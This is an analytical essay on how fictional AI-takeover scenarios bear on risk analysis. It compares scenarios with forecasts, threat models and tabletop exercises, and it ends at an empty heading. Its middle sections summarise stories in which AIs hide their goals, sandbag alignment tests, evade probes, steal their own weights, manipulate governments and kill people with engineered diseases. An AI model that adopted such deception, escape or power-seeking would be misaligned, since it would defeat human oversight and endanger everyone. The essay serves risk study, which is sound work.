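# What detailed stories of AI takeover contribute to risk analysis

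## What a takeover scenario is and how it differs from a forecast and a threat model

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world, against human wishes and in a way people cannot reverse. There are no past cases to count, so some researchers write detailed fictional accounts of how one might happen, step by step. LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, an index page on the forum where many of these pieces appeared, describes them as narratives that often make abstract risks more tangible. It is harder to tell whether they also help anyone judge the size of the risk, which depends first on what sort of claim a story makes.

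### The basic terms

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the things that decide who gets their way, such as armed forces, energy, money and the computers the AI runs on, and humans cannot take back control. For example, AI systems might run the major countries' power grids, banks and military supply lines and refuse government orders to hand them back, with no one able to force them. A general who used obedient AI systems to stage a coup would pose a different danger, because a human would hold power.

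"Loss of control" is a broader term than takeover, since a company could lose control of one model and suffer badly for it without AI taking over the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower bar, requiring only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who use the phrase usually have takeover in mind and often don't define control.

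A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a harmless example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to go to a location, which looked the same as collecting the coin until the coin moved. Misalignment does not necessarily lead to loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers might still contain a misaligned system with good enough safety measures.

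An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI. For example, a company might hand its research to AI agents that produce a better model in six months, and that model might produce the next one in three. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a possible loop, called a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents do the research and sabotage the tests that would have exposed their successor, so the company unknowingly deploys a more capable system that is still misaligned. A takeover does not require an intelligence explosion, but a writer who leaves it out needs another explanation of how a system that people could easily switch off became one that they could not.

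### One event in four forms

Suppose an AI company loses control of one of its models. There are at least four ways to set that event down.

A narrative scenario is a story about a single concrete sequence of events, with actors and usually dates. For example, in April 2029 an engineer in California notices that a model doing research for her company has been running jobs nobody requested. She reports it, but her manager, two weeks from a product launch, asks for another week of data. By the time the company tries to switch the model off, copies are running on rented machines in three countries. Each detail is specific enough for a reader to object to it, for example by doubting that the manager would wait.

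A forecast states how probable an outcome is or when it is likely to happen. For the same event, a forecaster might put an illustrative 4 percent chance on a leading AI company trying and failing, for at least 24 hours, to shut down one of its own models before 2031. This forecast leaves out the engineer and the manager and doesn't explain why the event would happen. But anyone can check it in 2031, and a forecaster who makes a few hundred such forecasts acquires a track record. A forecast can depend heavily on the exact wording of the outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave very different answers to two similar-sounding questions. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor.

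A threat model describes in general terms the causes, conditions and steps that could lead to a harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions for loss of control: AI systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, they have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people deploy them in settings that give the systems the access and opportunity to do harm. In the California case, the model could run and conceal work of its own, it tended to do so, and the company had let it start jobs and rent machines without a person's approval. These conditions don't depend on the year or the manager's launch date, and a safety team can check which of them it could remove. Some threat models are fault trees, diagrams that break an accident into causes joined by AND and OR so that analysts can combine probabilities. Convergence Analysis, a research group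 that works on AI governance, reserves the term "threat model" for pathways to existential catastrophe, which would leave out an incident at a single company.

A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play the actors in a developing crisis. The organizers would give the players the engineer's report, cast them as executives and officials, and see what they did, with no ending written in advance. RAND, the American policy research organization, runs such games about advanced AI. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 sessions of about two hours each, drawn from nine crisis scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, in which the players sat as a mock National Security Council committee and had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favored incompatible responses depending on whether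 they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they put great weight on quickly finding out who was behind an attack. These runs are evidence about how people might respond to such a crisis, but not about what AI systems would do, because the organizers wrote the attack into the scenario, including how far the agents had spread. That spread made an effective response look nearly impossible to the players.

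The narrative scenario covers the fewest possible futures of the four forms. Convergence Analysis cites a study that listed 14 uncertain features of AI's future, such as how fast the technology changes and who leads its development, and found that their possible values combine into 15,116,544 different futures, of which a story describes one. Convergence Analysis still recommends that researchers work through several scenarios at a time, partly because this helps them find questions worth forecasting.

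### Possible, plausible, probable

A writer may claim that the events in a story are possible, plausible or probable. Events are possible if nothing people know rules them out. They are plausible if what people know about AI, companies and governments lends each step some support. Calling them probable is a claim about how likely they are. The California story is surely possible. To call it plausible, someone would have to show that models do behave that way and that managers do give in to launch dates. To call it probable, they would have to weigh it against all the other ways April 2029 could go.

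Plausible and probable are easy to confuse. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI behavior, covering eight properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and graded how well each study measured what it set out to measure and whether its results would carry over to real use. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and they explicitly reject reading it as "unlikely". The evidence was weak largely because the experiments were artificial. The models tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead treats plausibility and likelihood as one scale, contrasting experts who find loss of control "implausible" with experts who find it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention.

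For some purposes, it is enough for a scenario to be plausible. Sarma and colleagues note that defense planners prepare for contingencies without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. The planners look for cases that are plausible, consequential and demanding.

AI stories differ in how strongly they claim to predict the future. The title of Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years", one of the best-known stories on the LessWrong list, claims only that a takeover might happen this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, claimed more for *What 2026 looks like* (2021), his year-by-year account of the early 2020s. He aimed for a history "as realistic (to me) as I can currently manage" and knew of no equally detailed alternative that struck him as clearly more plausible. One posting of the story is labeled "median future" and challenges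 anyone who later holds its errors against him to produce their own story from 2021 that is just as detailed and more accurate. Kokotajlo and colleagues likewise presented AI 2027, a dated scenario published in 2025, as their best guess.

Calling a story a "best guess" ranks it above its rivals, but the story may still be improbable. Even the best list anyone could write of next month's daily noon temperatures would almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

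### Where the practice comes from

In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, a young defense analyst at RAND, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the business magazine strategy+business. Millett (2009) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that in the 1950s Kahn used alternative paths to nuclear war to convince the U.S. Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. The word "scenario" came from the movies. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, repeat the tale that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because the more current term, "screenplay", did not sound dignified enough. Kahn reportedly liked that it emphasized creating a story rather than forecasting.

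The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the company's scenarios, dates its first exercise in scanning the horizon to 1967. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who led the work, writes that Shell planned six years ahead on the assumption that current trends would continue, while its own long-range studies pointed to a coming shortage of spare oil. An early trial in France combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. The four resulting scenarios were no help in making decisions, so the planners turned to what each of the actors involved would want. They calculated that Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, after which Iran would have reason to raise prices instead of output. They also learned to separate what was still uncertain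 from what was already determined, as when heavy rain on the upper Ganges means high water downstream within days. By Wack's account, Shell's managers were ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing, but he is not a neutral witness to that success.

Kahn and Wack both refused to attach probabilities to scenarios, and most of their successors have done the same. Spaniol and Rowland counted the words in 77 published definitions of "scenario" and found that "possible" and "plausible" were among the most common, while "probable" was not in the top 26. Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, disagrees with leaving probabilities out. He argues that executives drift toward whichever scenario they find most interesting, and that having to state a probability forces people to make their hidden assumptions explicit.

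Of the two founders, Kahn wrote scenarios as sequences of events, while Wack wrote them as alternative end states. Millett notes that how the world reached Wack's end states hardly mattered. Takeover stories return to Kahn's approach, with good reason, because much of the argument about AI takeover is about how it would happen.

Writing AI futures became a deliberate practice around 2021. Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021) set out a plan for a two-day event that June in which participants would write future histories, criticize the implausible parts of each other's drafts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), then revise and repeat. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) made this an ongoing effort, with writers revising until complaints about realism died down. One aim was to check whether abstract views about extinction or safety have any plausible concrete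 version. When applied to a plan, this check is now called scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a plausible, detailed story in which the plan works. Kokotajlo also made it a rule to write in chronological order. He wrote 2022 first and took it as given before writing 2023, whereas most stories, he observed, start from an ending and arrange events to reach it.

### Why there are so few, and how to judge them

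Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose "tales of doom" Kokotajlo cited as a model, was once asked online why people had written so few stories of this kind. He guessed at several reasons. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt its value and write vaguer ones that might still be true. It is unclear how anyone would use a concrete story, and most researchers have other work with a more definite benefit. The stories are slow and hard to write, and any that can be finished in a reasonable time will look obviously wrong to some reader with the right background. That is demoralizing, especially if others treat the mistake as refuting the author's whole view. Many of the people most interested in futurism also expected very fast progress, which leaves less to narrate. Christiano added that threat models are a broader category than concrete stories, and that he was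 less sure how much people had done on them.

Only his doubt about what anyone does with a story bears on risk analysis, and four tests help to settle it. Does the story expose a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate of the risk or narrow a disagreement about it? Does it distort judgment, for example by anchoring readers too closely to the first figure or picture they met? Can people with the right expertise check its necessary steps, the events without which the outcome would not follow? Does it add anything to a structured model that the model's builders would have missed?

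## Stories in which a misaligned AI takes over suddenly

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the pattern for these stories in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. His takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, programmers build an AI that needs their help to improve. In the second, it becomes better at AI research than they are and improves itself until it far surpasses them. In the third, it plans in secret while pretending to cooperate. In the fourth, it is strong enough to stop pretending, and it attacks. People die in the attack, or afterwards because the AI's construction projects leave them nowhere to live. Bostrom gave no dates, companies or characters.

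In each of four later stories, one AI or one line of AIs takes control through a plan that people understand too late. The fastest takeover takes about a month. The slowest story runs for five years, but only about three months pass between the first serious warning and people's last chance to keep control.

### Clippy

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Gwern tries to imagine a very fast takeover using only the kinds of neural networks and training effects that researchers already knew about. An annotated version links the plot to the research literature.

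In Gwern's story, a researcher at the company MoogleBook starts an experiment to satisfy a reviewer and goes out to the bars. The program, HQU, evolves neural networks and scores them on a vast range of games and tasks. The run is small enough that the company doesn't have to report it, so no ethics board reviews it. At three in the morning, one network acquires the concept of itself as an agent in the world. Gwern lists half a dozen possible causes, from a clever architecture to a hardware fault, and doesn't choose between them.

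HQU has learned to maximize a reward, and it understands that the reward is software on a computer that someone could take over. Its training text includes an old web page about "Clippy", an AI that behaves well until it can seize control and make paperclips. HQU is very good at predicting what a character will do next, and it considers a 0.001 percent chance that it is Clippy. Even at those odds, the reward from seizing its reward system outweighs everything else. So HQU starts to act slightly as Clippy would, treats its own actions as evidence, and raises its estimate of the chance that it is Clippy.

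The AI escapes through a badly built website, which it can reach because MoogleBook wants agents that have practiced on the live internet. It doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. If nobody has, staying hidden for years would be safer, but a single copy is easy to destroy, so it acts quickly. It steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and spreads to about a billion devices.

Only one institution comes close to stopping Clippy. A national laboratory has its own AI, which its builders have restricted so carefully that it thinks very slowly. It eventually tells its managers to push the big red button. They don't have the authority, so they run the analysis again, and Clippy destroys the laboratory in the meantime. Governments finally shut down much of the internet, but this hurts people more than it hurts Clippy. The story describes the killing in only a few lines, which mention self-replicating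 nanomachines and hint that people also use their nuclear weapons. Clippy then turns its attention to the stars.

The research links support the story's opening much better than its ending. Even for the opening, they show only that the individual elements exist, and it would still take a good deal of luck for them to combine in one night.

### U3

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) replaces the lucky experiment with the ordinary business of an AI company. Joshua Clymer worked on technical AI safety at Redwood Research, according to *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that includes a narrated version of the story.

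The plot starts in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. The company uses them in self-improvement loops, in which each model helps train the next, and this produces a far more powerful system called U3. U3 soon automates the company's research. Its internal reasoning is unreadable, and some staff worry about what it wants. But the company is racing rivals at home and abroad, and its leaders largely ignore these worries. U3 has developed its own goals, which it hides by acting cooperative.

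Once U3 is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every kind of thinking, it secretly takes control of the company's computers and spreads from there. It uses false intelligence reports to draw the United States and China into a war, and engineered diseases then kill most of those who survive the war. U3 keeps a small number of people alive in enclosed habitats.

In Gwern's story, the developer, MoogleBook, never learns what it has made. In Clymer's story, some people at the company that develops U3 suspect the truth and say so. The company's failure is therefore in how it responds, not in detection. Better detection would have helped MoogleBook, but it might have done little for U3's developer.

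### How AI 2027 came about

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the same kind of story in much more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI after writing his 2021 story, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. His coauthors were Eli Lifland, who ranked first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked on AI hardware; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style.

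They wrote in chronological order, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story has two endings. The first, in which AI takes over, came from asking at each point what seemed most plausible next. The second came from going back to a late branching point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The hopeful ending is therefore a best guess at how things could go well, which is a weaker claim than a best guess at how things will go. It is also not meant as a recommended plan.

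*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later because the possible dates stretch much further into the future than into the past. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", roughly one that moves faster than four-fifths of the futures they had in mind. The medians have kept moving since. For example, Kokotajlo's date for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers was at one point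 late 2029, and the AI Futures Project later moved it up to mid-2028.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

*AI 2027* uses a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind. The main Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind and has far fewer chips.

OpenBrain builds each model largely to speed up the research that leads to the next. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

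| Model | Date in the story | Ability | Research multiplier | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Codes well, but fails at long tasks | 1.5, later 2 | Tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost matches top experts at running experiments | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better than any human | 4, rising to 10 by June | Misaligned, but not plotting |
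| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | About 50 | Working against OpenBrain |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far beyond any human at AI research | Not given | Loyal to Agent-4 |

The multiplier grows more slowly than the workforce. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, but the copies have to wait for experiments, which need chips.

Two events in early 2027 strongly affect the rest of the story. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which keeps DeepCent close enough that any pause at OpenBrain looks dangerous. In March, OpenBrain's researchers let Agent-3 reason in long lists of numbers instead of written words. This makes it more capable, but people can no longer read its reasoning. AI 2027 concedes that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, the story would be "importantly different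 and more optimistic".

Nobody at OpenBrain chooses Agent-4's goals. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part of it concerns honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, training rewards answers that merely look honest as well as honest ones. Agent-4 develops a mix of drives to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It sees OpenBrain's rules as burdensome, much as a chief executive might see regulations.

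This outcome is only one of many the authors considered. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that they had given it a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%", because an AI's exact goal is hard to predict. The plot could still work with a different goal, as long as that goal also gave the AI a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.

### The vote over Agent-4

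OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to check Agent-4. In September 2027, Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if they had been putting part of their ability into doing the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. But each anomaly could have an innocent explanation, DeepCent is two months behind, and Agent-4 already runs much of the company, including its cybersecurity.

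A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. In response, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company, and in October the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, but a different side wins in each.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 never tries to escape, since it gains more by staying useful. It designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over the committee, then the administration, with excellent advice and good results. AI 2027 maintains that Agent-5 would still win them over if it were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

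Agent-5 gains physical power because people give it permission. In 2028, it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about America to the Chinese government. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI runs the factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The two AIs then negotiate a peace treaty, under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor that secretly serves the AIs' goals. In mid-2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons to take the remaining land, and keeps scans of its victims' brains.

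In the slowdown ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the committee first cuts off Agent-4's shared memory, so its copies have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and asks isolated copies the same questions. The copies cannot agree on a story and contradict each other, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It returns to an older design and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, and researchers use what they learn from it to build an aligned successor. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The government makes up for the lost speed by giving OpenBrain the computers of its American rivals.

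By April 2028, OpenBrain has built its first superintelligence, and its human researchers can't keep up with it. AIs wrote most of the tests it passed. If the researchers have made a mistake, they won't find out until it is too late. In this ending they have made no such mistake, and people live in great comfort, but a committee of perhaps 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI. Alexander calls their rule "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten.

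### The research behind AI 2027

Five research supplements accompany the story. The timelines forecast, which an outside critic later audited, estimates when an AI will code better than any human. It draws on measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of coding task AIs could complete had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The takeoff forecast argues that going from such a coder to superintelligence could take about a year. It estimates how long each stage would take human researchers, then shortens the estimate to allow for help from AI. The other three supplements cover computing power, the goals AIs might end up with, and the security failures that make the theft of Agent-2 believable.

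Some supplements shaped the plot more than others. The compute figures went directly into the story, and early work on goals largely determined the AIs' goals in it. The timelines and takeoff models served mostly as a check on a plot already in progress.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that a company can avoid most of the delays from factories and regulators by automating AI research before other work. Superintelligence can therefore arrive in a world that has otherwise changed little.

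AI 2027 describes its forecast as substantially more grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. By October 2027, the story relies on guesses about the strategy of AIs smarter than its authors, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The outcome also depends on the committee's vote, which no supplement covers.

### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put their story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book of argument published in September 2025. SuperSummary's study guide to the book goes through the plot chapter by chapter.

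In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic has trained Sable, a model that has a humanlike memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic gives it 200,000 chips for one night to work on hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book came out. Sable thinks in lists of numbers and produces more than a trillion of them that night, according to the book as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

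Sable's training has strengthened its tendencies to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently. Galvanic has trained it not to escape, but its way of thinking changes so much during the night that these safeguards no longer detect the thoughts they were meant to catch. Sable knows that Galvanic will adjust it in the morning to reinforce whatever thoughts produced good answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have while it solves a few of the problems. It leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone because a proof would attract attention.

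Galvanic is pleased with Sable and sells it to corporate customers. Copies of Sable begin to coordinate. Sable steals its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, and secretly runs itself on 2,000 stolen or diverted chips. Further training could make it smarter but might also change its goals. Its makers failed to solve this problem, and Sable doesn't understand itself well enough to solve it either. So it stays at roughly the same level of intelligence and gathers money, helpers and access to laboratories, while sabotaging rival AI projects.

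Some military laboratories remain out of Sable's reach. Sable causes a pandemic to weaken human control without losing the people who keep its computers running. A smaller version of Sable designs the treatments, and people give it every available chip. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months. The shortage of workers ends resistance to automation, and robots replace the dead. Three years after that first night, Sable understands its own workings, improves itself without changing its goals, and becomes superintelligent. It builds molecular machines and spreads them across the planet, and the last people die from the attack or from the heat.

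Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer this story as a forecast. On the book's website, they write that they chose the setup "because it's plausible and easy to write" and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the story's details. Those arguments are that AIs will be hard to align and will not be powerless. They explain on another page, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they picked an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the plot could have jumped straight to superintelligence.

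AI in Context, a video project of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, later retold the story with technology closer to current models. In its version, Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. The plot still ends the same way, so it does not depend on the technology invented for the original story.

### The steps the stories share

In all four stories, the takeover requires four conditions: the AI becomes more capable than the people overseeing it, its goals differ from the intended ones, the people who could stop it fail to do so, and it gains physical power that doesn't depend on human cooperation.

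The stories differ more in the AI's route to takeover than in these steps. Locking down the computers might stop Clippy or Sable, but it would not stop Agent-5, which people invite into the government. Sable also departs from Bostrom's order, because it cripples humanity before it becomes superintelligent. A reader who doubts that AI could improve itself very quickly can therefore object to most of *AI 2027* on those grounds, but not to the first two-thirds of Sable's story.

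In the table, a step is "argued" if the author gives reasons or evidence for it, such as cited research, a supplement or a nonfiction chapter, and "narrated" if it simply happens in the plot. An argued step may still be wrong. Three of the four stories only narrate the failure to stop the AI, although that failure depends on human institutions, which people know far more about than about superintelligence.

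| Step | Clippy | U3 | Agent-4 and Agent-5 | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: the AI outgrows its overseers | Lucky overnight run (argued in part) | AI automates its own development (narrated, from current trends) | AI automates its own development (argued) | New training methods and one huge run (narrated) |
| Shared: its goals are wrong | It wants the reward itself (argued) | Goals drift out of sight (narrated) | Training rewards looking honest (argued) | Training leaves unintended preferences (argued) |
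| Shared: nobody stops it | No one is watching, then officials are too slow (narrated) | Leaders ignore warnings during a race (narrated) | Committee votes 6–4 to continue (narrated) | Safeguards miss it and the company carries on (argued) |
| Shared: it gains independent physical power | Nanomachines (narrated) | Its own industry, after war and disease (narrated) | Robot factories that governments allow (argued) | Pandemic, robots, then molecular machines (narrated) |
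| Differs: how it gets beyond its developer's control | Breaks out (narrated) | Takes over the company's computers, then spreads (narrated) | People give it authority (narrated) | Steals its own weights (narrated) |
| Differs: whether superintelligence comes before the attack on humanity | Yes (narrated) | Yes (narrated) | Yes (argued) | No, three years after the first night (narrated) |
| Differs: what happens to people | Killed (narrated) | A few kept alive (narrated) | Almost all killed, brain scans kept (narrated) | All killed (argued) |

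## Stories in which people lose control gradually

People could lose control of the world without any AI planning to take it. Since 2019, several writers have described futures in which many AI systems each do an ordinary job, while people's influence shrinks until they can't get it back. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as the takeover in *AI 2027*, while an accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that aren't existential alone but together cross a critical threshold.

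In Kasirzadeh's own scenario, manipulation by AI assistants, security breaches, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly converge until society collapses. Such a collapse would be a takeover only if AI systems ended up in control, as they do in the best-known gradual stories.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano told a two-part story of AI failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubted the stereotypical story, in which a powerful, malicious AI takes its makers by surprise.

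Part I begins with the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Police can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes they prevented. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it will improve people's ability to reduce reported crime much faster than their ability to reduce actual crime. Suppose a city rewards its policing software for cutting complaints. Both preventing burglaries and making complaints harder to file would cut them, and training will favor whatever works best. Christiano expects the same to happen with company profits and with laws that only seem to solve problems.

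For a while, people notice these tricks and respond with better metrics and rules against manipulation. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct through their own reasoning, so they use AI to make the corrections, and that AI also needs a measurable goal. Christiano expects that a country that refused to go along would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

In "What Failure Looks Like", Paul Christiano gives no moment at which the loss of control becomes irreversible, and he thinks there may be none that people would agree on. Many people sense that something has gone wrong. But they really are getting richer for a while, and experts can reasonably argue that the AI systems' goals are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. By the time anyone tries to fix the problem on a large scale, millions of systems pursuing simple goals are working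 against the attempt.

Part II adds AI systems that seek influence. Such a system has a reason to do well in training, because good performance gets it trusted and used, so its score looks the same as that of a system that only wants to do its job. Christiano didn't know how often influence-seeking systems would arise. They are more likely because many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence. But training changes a system gradually, and might give it roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to fake them.

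Testing can make things worse, because if people give more power to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way for a system to get power. Small failures do occur in these stories, such as an automated company that steals money and disappears. But prevention is expensive and nobody can say how large the overall danger is, so people wait for a clear warning. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

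In Christiano's story, people can no longer regain control once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not survive many systems failing together. An influence-seeking system gains most by behaving well until that point, when securing influence after a breakdown becomes more valuable to it. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first failures, which then spread. The systems don't have to conspire, because the same change in incentives affects all of them at once. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

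### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch left out even the influence-seeking in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means having several powerful actors instead of one.

In Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that hold back begin to lose business. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster. Once the group includes miners, builders, power suppliers and robot manufacturers, it no longer needs anything from outside. Critch calls this network the production web. One of its companies then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software, and within a few years most of the human workers have left with generous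 retirement packages.

Each company roughly aims to maximize production in its industry. Its actual objective is a large set of opaque numbers, which its developers tuned to produce good business results in the early days of the boom. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Lawsuits fail because American-style antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are a danger, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them to survive. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

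Critch then changes the details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of being bypassed. In a fast version, automated organizations trading in a new digital currency start to cover the planet with factories at the beginning of the second year. The ending stays the same, and he compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if the person in front changes or someone wanders off. He calls such a process "robust agent-agnostic", meaning it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

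Rewriting a story in this way is an easy method for finding which steps are necessary. In these versions, the ending depends on competition to produce more, but not on the order in which jobs disappear. However, one writer produced all the versions, so they show only that he could reach the same ending in several ways.

Competition alone can't explain the ending, either. A fully automated company whose software served its shareholders' real interests could trade in the web just as efficiently, and its shareholders presumably wouldn't want it to use up their drinking water. The ending therefore also depends on companies having misaligned objectives that their owners can't correct. Critch considers it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give the AI systems better preferences and to reduce the competitive pressure.

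### An economy that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general version, which is closer to a threat model than a story. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI abilities never increase suddenly and no AI systems coordinate to seek power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. But the systems also need human work, and it argues that this need matters more than it seems because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. People get most of the money they spend from work, so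 their ability to choose what to buy also depends on somebody needing that work.

AI could break this link in steps. Companies that keep humans closely involved in decisions lose to companies that don't. Employers and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes replacing people even more attractive. As wages shrink, people have less power as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win business while their work drifts away from human values, the drift can start well before AI works alone.

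Economic growth is a misleading measure of how much control people have in these stories. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative form of disempowerment, in which people stay rich and total output keeps rising, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

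According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. By this standard, people who lost control of the economy would not be permanently disempowered if they could still regain it by voting. Kulveit and colleagues expect the means of restoring influence to fail together, because economic power can be used to gain political and cultural power. The result is less clearly a takeover "against human wishes" than in the Clippy story, since people agree to most of the steps and object only to the outcome.

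### How the gradual and sudden stories differ

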